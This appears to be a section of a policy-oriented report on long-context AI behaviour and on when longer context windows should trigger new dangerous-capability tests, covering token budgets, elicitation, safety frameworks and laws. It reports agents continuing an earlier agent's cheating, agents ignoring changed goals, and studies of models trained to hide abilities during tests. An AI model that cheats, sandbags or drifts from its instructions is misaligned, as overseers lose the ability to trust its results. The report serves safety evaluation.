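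In the inherited-drift experiments, several models continued a bad pattern without being told to, but the results don't show that the pattern spreads to other subjects. Menon and colleagues also had agents rank patients in a simulated emergency room, and found that the influence of earlier behaviour depended strongly on the setting. Reviewing a long record of another agent's cheating won't necessarily make a model cheat, but an agent that continues the work needs closer checking.

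### Testing the explanations

One explanation for these changes is that as text accumulates, the original instructions make up a smaller part of the context and have less influence. Another is that the model imitates the pattern of earlier replies, including its own. A third is that developers do most safety training on short inputs, so it may carry over poorly to long ones.

Arike and colleagues tested dilution by replacing the whole profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. If distance from the instructions caused the drift, the agents should have drifted as much as they did with the real history, but in almost every case they drifted much less. The researchers then restored the user messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool results with meaningless sentences. The agents did worse afterwards when the context contained more of these sentences,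 and the models most prone to drift in the original test tended to get worse by the most. These results favour imitation as the explanation, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

Laban and colleagues' results suggest that a model's earlier replies also lower its performance in ordinary conversations. On four kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it received the whole instruction in one message and 59.1% when it received the instruction one piece at a time. Its score rose to 76.6% when the user repeated all the pieces at the end, so scattering the instruction was part of the problem. But that was still 14 points lower than without the earlier conversation, even though the final message contained everything the model needed.

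*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tests this more directly by removing the model's past replies from these conversations while keeping the user's messages. This recovered part of the lost performance. In one case, the model had invented a detail early on and carried it through to a wrong final answer. In another, it kept repeating faulty reasoning until it concluded that the problem was impossible.

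Menon and colleagues found the same weakness when agents continued their own work. After each agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers changed its standing instructions so that its goal was to reduce emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually succeeded, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Reasoning may help a model check its instructions before it continues a pattern, but in Laban and colleagues' study, the two reasoning models deteriorated about as much as the others, partly because their longer replies contained more assumptions.

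Training on short inputs and context rot are both plausible causes of the refusal results. Imitation can't explain them, because random padding contains no behaviour to copy. A developer could test the role of safety training by giving one copy of a model safety training on short conversations and another copy the same amount on long ones, then comparing their refusals at each length.

In the studies of delusional users, the effect of a long conversation depended heavily on the model. The same 116 turns made some models less safe and others safer, so neither the conversation's length nor its content can explain the change alone. Imitation could help a safer model, because its own early warnings become part of the pattern it continues. To test this, researchers could delete the model's warnings from the conversation but keep the user's messages. If the model still intervened strongly, it would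 be responding to the user's condition and not just repeating its earlier caution.

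## Should a longer context window trigger new tests for dangerous capabilities?

A longer context window warrants a new test when it takes a model beyond the settings its developer has already tested. Window length alone would be a poor rule, because in tests of cyberattacks, where the evidence is best, large gains have come from raising the total number of tokens an agent may use without changing the window. Company policies and US state laws mostly leave developers to decide whether a longer window matters. The EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring a new assessment.

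### A result holds for the settings tested

Developers test new models for capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or breaking into well-defended networks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A safety framework like this sets a threshold for each dangerous capability. Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add safeguards or hold the model back.

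A model's score on a dangerous-capability test depends on the inference configuration. Suppose a model solves 40% of the tasks with a short prompt, and the threshold is 60%. The developer then raises the context window from 200,000 tokens to a million, so that a user can include a technical manual and several hundred worked examples. If the extra material adds 10 points, the model scores 50% and stays below the threshold. If it adds 25 points, the model scores 65% and crosses the threshold, even though its weights haven't changed.

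The developer can allow for this with a safety margin, acting before the measured score reaches the threshold. With a 15-point margin, it acts at 45%. The model passes at 40%, and a 25-point gain from long prompts would still take it over the threshold unnoticed. With a 25-point margin, the developer acts at 35%, which is safe whether long prompts add 10 points or 25. But if they add only 10, the developer has restricted the model unnecessarily.

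Sampling error makes it harder to decide whether to test again. On a test of 100 tasks, a score of 40% is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. A new test can also fail to show that a model has crossed a threshold. If the threshold is 60%, a model with a true success rate of 65% will score below it about one time in eight. A safety margin therefore has to cover sampling error as well as any gain from new settings.

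### How much a model can gain without retraining

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure such gains. For techniques such as better prompting, tools, scaffolds and choosing the best of several answers, the researchers estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. If a technique raises a model's score from 40% to 50%, and training with five times the compute would do the same, the technique is worth a factor of five. Most of the techniques were worth more than that, and some more than 20. The models are now very old, but the survey showed that a developer could not treat a finished model's abilities as fixed.

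The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has measured how the budget for each attempt affects much newer models. In March 2026, its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* presented tests run with the security company Irregular. AISI let agents use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular let them take up to 1,000 turns. Recent models made productive use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allowed. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

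AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends this work to other subjects.

| Test | Total tokens allowed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (two test sets) | 1 million to 10 million | Performance up about 25% |
| Maths and academic questions | 1 million to 5 million | Performance up about 22% |
| Cyber tasks, length at which the best models succeed 80% of the time | 2.5 million to 50 million | From about 2 hours to 14 hours of human work |
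| Health questions (HealthBench) | Beyond the usual budget | No further gain |

AISI suggests that more tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack, and help little when feedback is weak or absent. That would explain the health result. It also means a gain measured in cybersecurity is a poor guide to the gain in biology, where a model can't run the experiment itself.

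On the cyber tasks, the success rate rose by about the same number of points each time the budget doubled. In symbols,

s(T) = s₀ + g × log₂(T/T₀),

where s₀ is the success rate at a starting budget T₀, T is the new budget and g is the gain per doubling. Take the model that scores 40%, and suppose that the developer tested it with 2.5 million tokens and that g is 4 points. The formula predicts 57% at 50 million tokens and 60% at 80 million, so the larger budget alone would take the model to the threshold. AISI's own illustration is steeper. It describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which is more than 5 points per doubling. The line can't continue for ever, since no model scores above 100%, and some models level off much sooner.

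Token budgets matter because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run of each task with the time a skilled person would need, and found that token use grew roughly as the human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If the test had been capped at 2.5 million tokens, every model would have failed, including those that could complete it with a larger budget.

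The cap can also distort comparisons over time. For models released in the year before the study, the trend in the length of cyber tasks they could complete was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from the extra budget. AISI has kept the lower cap for some measurements because, without it, success rates were so high that it could no longer calculate a time horizon.

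### Window length and total tokens are separate settings

None of these results measures the effect of a longer window. AISI's agents worked through up to 50 million tokens inside a fixed context window by compacting their history whenever the window filled up. The window limits how much an agent can take into account at once, while the token budget limits how much it can read and write over the whole attempt. A developer could make a failing agent succeed by letting it run longer, even with the window left at 200,000 tokens.

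The interaction between the two settings can also mislead evaluators. The agent described in an earlier section takes 200 steps of 3,000 tokens each. If it keeps its full history in a million-token window and every token it rereads counts toward the budget, it reaches the 50-million-token cap at about step 182 and fails to finish. With compaction in a 200,000-token window, the same agent finishes after about 19 million tokens. An evaluator comparing the two results could conclude that the longer window made the model less capable, when it only made each step use more of the budget. Test reports therefore need to state whether cached tokens count toward the budget.

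A budget can also cover many short attempts instead of one long one. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts give an agent a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who can see which attempt worked needs only one success. Making more short attempts doesn't require a longer context window, though a single long attempt may.

To separate the effects, an evaluator can test the same weights under four combinations of settings. The scores below are illustrative.

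| Window | 2.5 million tokens in total | 50 million tokens in total |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 tokens, with compaction | 40% | 58% |
| 1 million tokens | 43% | 62% |

In this example, the larger budget adds 18 or 19 points and the longer window adds 3 or 4. Neither change alone reaches a 60% threshold, but the two together do. A developer that tested each change separately against the original settings would have approved both.

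Measurements of real agents make a small effect of this kind plausible. In the studies of compaction described earlier, a longer window raised a small model's score by several points, while larger models did about as well with a shorter one. Those studies used ordinary tasks. A longer window could help more with finding a flaw in a program that depends on several distant pieces of code, but nobody has published a comparison of window lengths on such tasks with everything else held constant.

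### Can examples in a prompt replace fine-tuning?

A longer window also fits more demonstrations, which can raise scores on some tasks by tens of points. This matters for elicitation, which is evaluators' effort to bring out the most a model can do. If a developer has already fine-tuned a copy of the model on the dangerous task and tested that copy, testing with a thousand examples in the prompt might reveal little more.

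In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid models' abilities by training the models to imitate a weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to restore them in full.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning as ways to recover abilities that models had been trained to hide. Some of the models were password-locked, and others were trained to hide the ability more thoroughly. Prompting recovered the ability in both kinds on multiple-choice questions, but on coding tasks only fine-tuning worked on the more resistant models. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever possible. A failed prompt is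 therefore weak evidence that an ability is absent, at least for small models and prompts far shorter than a million tokens.

Prompting a model with examples can sometimes achieve more than fine-tuning it. In the experiments on sorting requests, prompts often beat a low-compute form of fine-tuning when examples were scarce. When Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on Kalamang sentences, it translated worse than with the same sentences in its prompt. A careful evaluator would try both methods, because a customer who can't change the weights can still fill the context window with examples. A prompt with many examples of dangerous work may weaken the model's refusals as well as teach it the task. Capability tests usually run with the safeguards off to separate these effects, so a developer that lengthens the window needs a separate test of whether the safeguards still work.

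### When company policies require another test

Anthropic used to have a rule that covered such improvements. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a full assessment of a model that was notably more capable than the last one tested, defined as a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines training compute with better methods. The policy also required one when "six months' worth of finetuning and other capability elicitation methods" had accumulated. Using a long window better, without changing the model's weights, would have counted as elicitation, so the policy would eventually have required a new assessment, though not as soon as the window grew.

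Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February, now relies on regular Risk Reports that cover all of the company's deployed models, with a discussion between reports when Anthropic deploys a model that is "significantly more capable". An update in May refined the rules for reporting on individual models between the regular reports. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, as the current one. A longer context window isn't a trigger in itself. It would require a discussion between reports only if Anthropic judged that it had made the model significantly more capable. Otherwise, the next Risk Report would have to take it into account.

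The wording in OpenAI's framework fits a longer window best. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI commits to assessing new frontier models and "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes the earlier report no longer reasonably applicable. Its examples are enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights and significant new features. Raising the limit from 200,000 tokens to a million could well be a significant new feature, but it would require a new assessment only if OpenAI decided that the old report no longer applied. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity.

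The same framework treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, as AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes. It also distinguishes "Scalable Evaluations", which need few resources and which the company can run often, from rarer and more thorough "Deep Dives". That division would suit changes in settings, because a developer could run Scalable Evaluations after every change and save Deep Dives for changes that raise the score.

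Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies mainly on a safety margin. Its first version, from 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version instead provides for "early warning evaluations", with an alert threshold low enough to leave time before the model reaches a critical level. Evaluators are supposed to give the model suitable scaffolds and other aids, so that they test the systems people are likely to build with it. The company reassesses later versions of a model if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. A longer window on the same weights would count if Google found such an improvement, but under the framework the longer window alone isn't a reason to look for one.

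All three policies therefore have the same weakness. They require the developer to retest if the model has become more capable, but the developer may need a test to find out whether it has.

### What the EU code and US state laws add

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company policies like these as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The laws adopted the idea of published frameworks and thresholds, but they differ in how they treat a model that changes after release.

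The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. A company that has signed the code must update its report on a model when the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" change materially in a way that undermines the case for the model's safety. The code's examples include further training, new tools and an "increase in inference compute", meaning the computation a model uses when it runs. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model on the market.

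A longer window isn't on that list, but it gives the model access to more information at once and usually increases the computation per request. A material gain from a longer window on unchanged weights would therefore count. The code also requires lighter tests at suitable points during a model's life, and mentions inference compute as one way to define them. A company could set one at a doubling of the window. The code also requires a safety margin to allow for improvements after the assessment and for tests that did not bring out everything the model could do.

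California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but large developers have to explain in their own frameworks how they decide what qualifies. The phrase most naturally means a change to the model, and the law's definition of a frontier model counts the compute used for fine-tuning and other material modifications. Raising the context limit for customers without changing the weights uses no training compute, so it would probably not count unless the developer's own framework included it. Even if it did count, the law would immediately require only a report, and the developer's framework would determine the tests.

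New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments have brought it close to the Californian law, so the same reading probably applies. A company that operates in all these places has to meet the strictest rule. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the Californian and European requirements in one document, and treats catastrophic risks under SB 53 and systemic risks under the EU law together. In practice, the European rule on inference compute may determine when a US developer tests a longer window.

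### What system cards report about settings

Developers release leading models with a system card that reports the results of their safety tests. To know whether a longer window would matter, readers need the test settings as well as the scores. AISI recommends reporting the limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. In March 2026, it found that some organisations did so but that the practice was not yet consistent.

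OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI determined that both models reach its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biology and chemistry, and that Astra also reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement. These decisions show which level each model reached, but not how many tokens or demonstrations it took to get there.

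Anthropic had experts work on difficult biology problems with help from Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same weights as Fable 5.2 but looser safeguards. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants judged that they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in another. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. The results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) don't include the window length, token budget or number of demonstrations, so we can't tell from them whether the experts pasted in a hundred papers or asked short questions.

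That matters because the card describes the model as highly capable at supporting literature review, where a long window could help most, but poor at judging which ideas are new. If this weak judgement limits the participants, a longer window may add little. To find out, Anthropic would have to give some participants a model with a shorter window, or at least record how much of the window each participant used.

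Anthropic reported how Claude Fable 5.1 behaved in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, both with and without the system prompt from Anthropic's own app, so developers who leave that prompt out can see what to expect. A system card could similarly report the results of a cyber capability test at two context window lengths.

In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the models had to break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. A successful run typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but that AISI noted it might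 have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Sol's failure is therefore not evidence of a permanent limit.

### A specific trigger or one test at full length?

A rule could require new tests whenever a developer doubles the context window. The case for a specific trigger like this is that outsiders can check it against the advertised limit, so the developer can't avoid testing by deciding that nothing important has changed. The doubling should be measured from the longest window tested, because a developer could otherwise raise the limit by 90% several times and never trigger the rule. A trigger would have applied to Claude Opus 4.6, whose standard window grew fivefold in 2026 under the same name and version number.

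A rule based on the advertised context window covers only what a company sells. It wouldn't apply when a customer adds compaction, lets an agent run for 50 million tokens or makes 20 attempts. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can extend its window long after the developer has finished testing, and a thief who steals a closed model's weights isn't bound by the customer limit either.

Testing once before release, at the full length the weights can handle, avoids most of these problems. If a developer has trained a model for a million tokens but plans to offer 200,000 at first, it can run the dangerous-capability tests at a million. It then needs no new test when it raises the customer limit. Evaluators should still try several lengths and budgets, rather than only filling the window, and keep the best result, because context rot can lower a model's score when the prompt contains irrelevant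 material.

The weakness of relying on a single test is that its safety margin has to cover improvements nobody has invented yet. Anthropic's first policy included a buffer for a sixfold increase in effective compute. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. Some of its tests had also left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or choosing the best of several attempts. If a test underestimates what the model can already do, less of the margin is left for later improvements.

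A margin that was wide enough at release may also be too narrow a year later, even if the context window never changes. AISI points out that the price per token keeps falling, so a budget that only a government could afford this year may soon be within reach of a small group. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical cost on Zero Energy was less than half that of its predecessor, released about two and a half months earlier.

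The cost of retesting depends mainly on whether people have to take part. AISI's runs with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60. Twelve runs on Zero Energy at the typical price would cost about $2,000, so testing four combinations of window and budget would cost about $8,000. The biology exercise, by contrast, took 512 hours of expert time for one model under one set of conditions, if all the participants in both scenarios worked for the full 16 hours. Repeating it for every change of settings would be slow and expensive.

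Building a test that can still detect a change may take more work than running it. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and two models solved it in every completed run the first time they were tested. Repeating the test with a longer window couldn't show a higher success rate, but it could show whether the models finish faster or at lower cost. Irregular's measure, cost per success, would capture a change in cost. If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds 5% of the time, each success costs $40 on average. If an attempt with a larger budget costs $10 and succeeds 40% of the time, each success costs $25. A longer window that cut the cost per success to $5 would make attacks more affordable even if the most difficult task a model can solve stayed the same.

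Frequent retests also produce false alarms. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50%, below the threshold of 60%. On a test of 100 tasks, it will score 60% or more about 3% of the time. If the developer repeats the test after 20 harmless changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 44%. Each false alarm could delay a useful feature or lead to restrictions on researchers who depend on the model. Developers can reduce this problem by using tests with more tasks and by confirming any alarm with a second, independent test before acting on it.

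The two approaches work better together. Before release, a developer could test the model at the longest window and largest token budget it can run, with tools, demonstrations and a fine-tuned copy, and publish those limits. Later changes within the limits would need no new test. For a change beyond them, the developer would first run a cheap automated test comparing the old and new settings, then a full assessment only if the gain used up much of the margin below the threshold. In the example at the start of this section, a move from one million tokens to four million could go ahead if it added 3 points to the score of 40%. A 12-point gain would justify the full assessment, because it would leave only 8 points before the threshold, less than the uncertainty of a 100-task test.

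Such a rule would also need a deadline for retesting even if the developer has changed nothing, because customers' scaffolds improve and tokens get cheaper. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", the point at which extra tokens stop helping a model solve harder tasks, and to predict results at high budgets from cheaper runs. Evaluators could look for the same levelling-off as the context window grows. If a model's score on a dangerous task is flat from 200,000 tokens to a million, a further extension is less worrying than if the score was still rising at the longest window tested.
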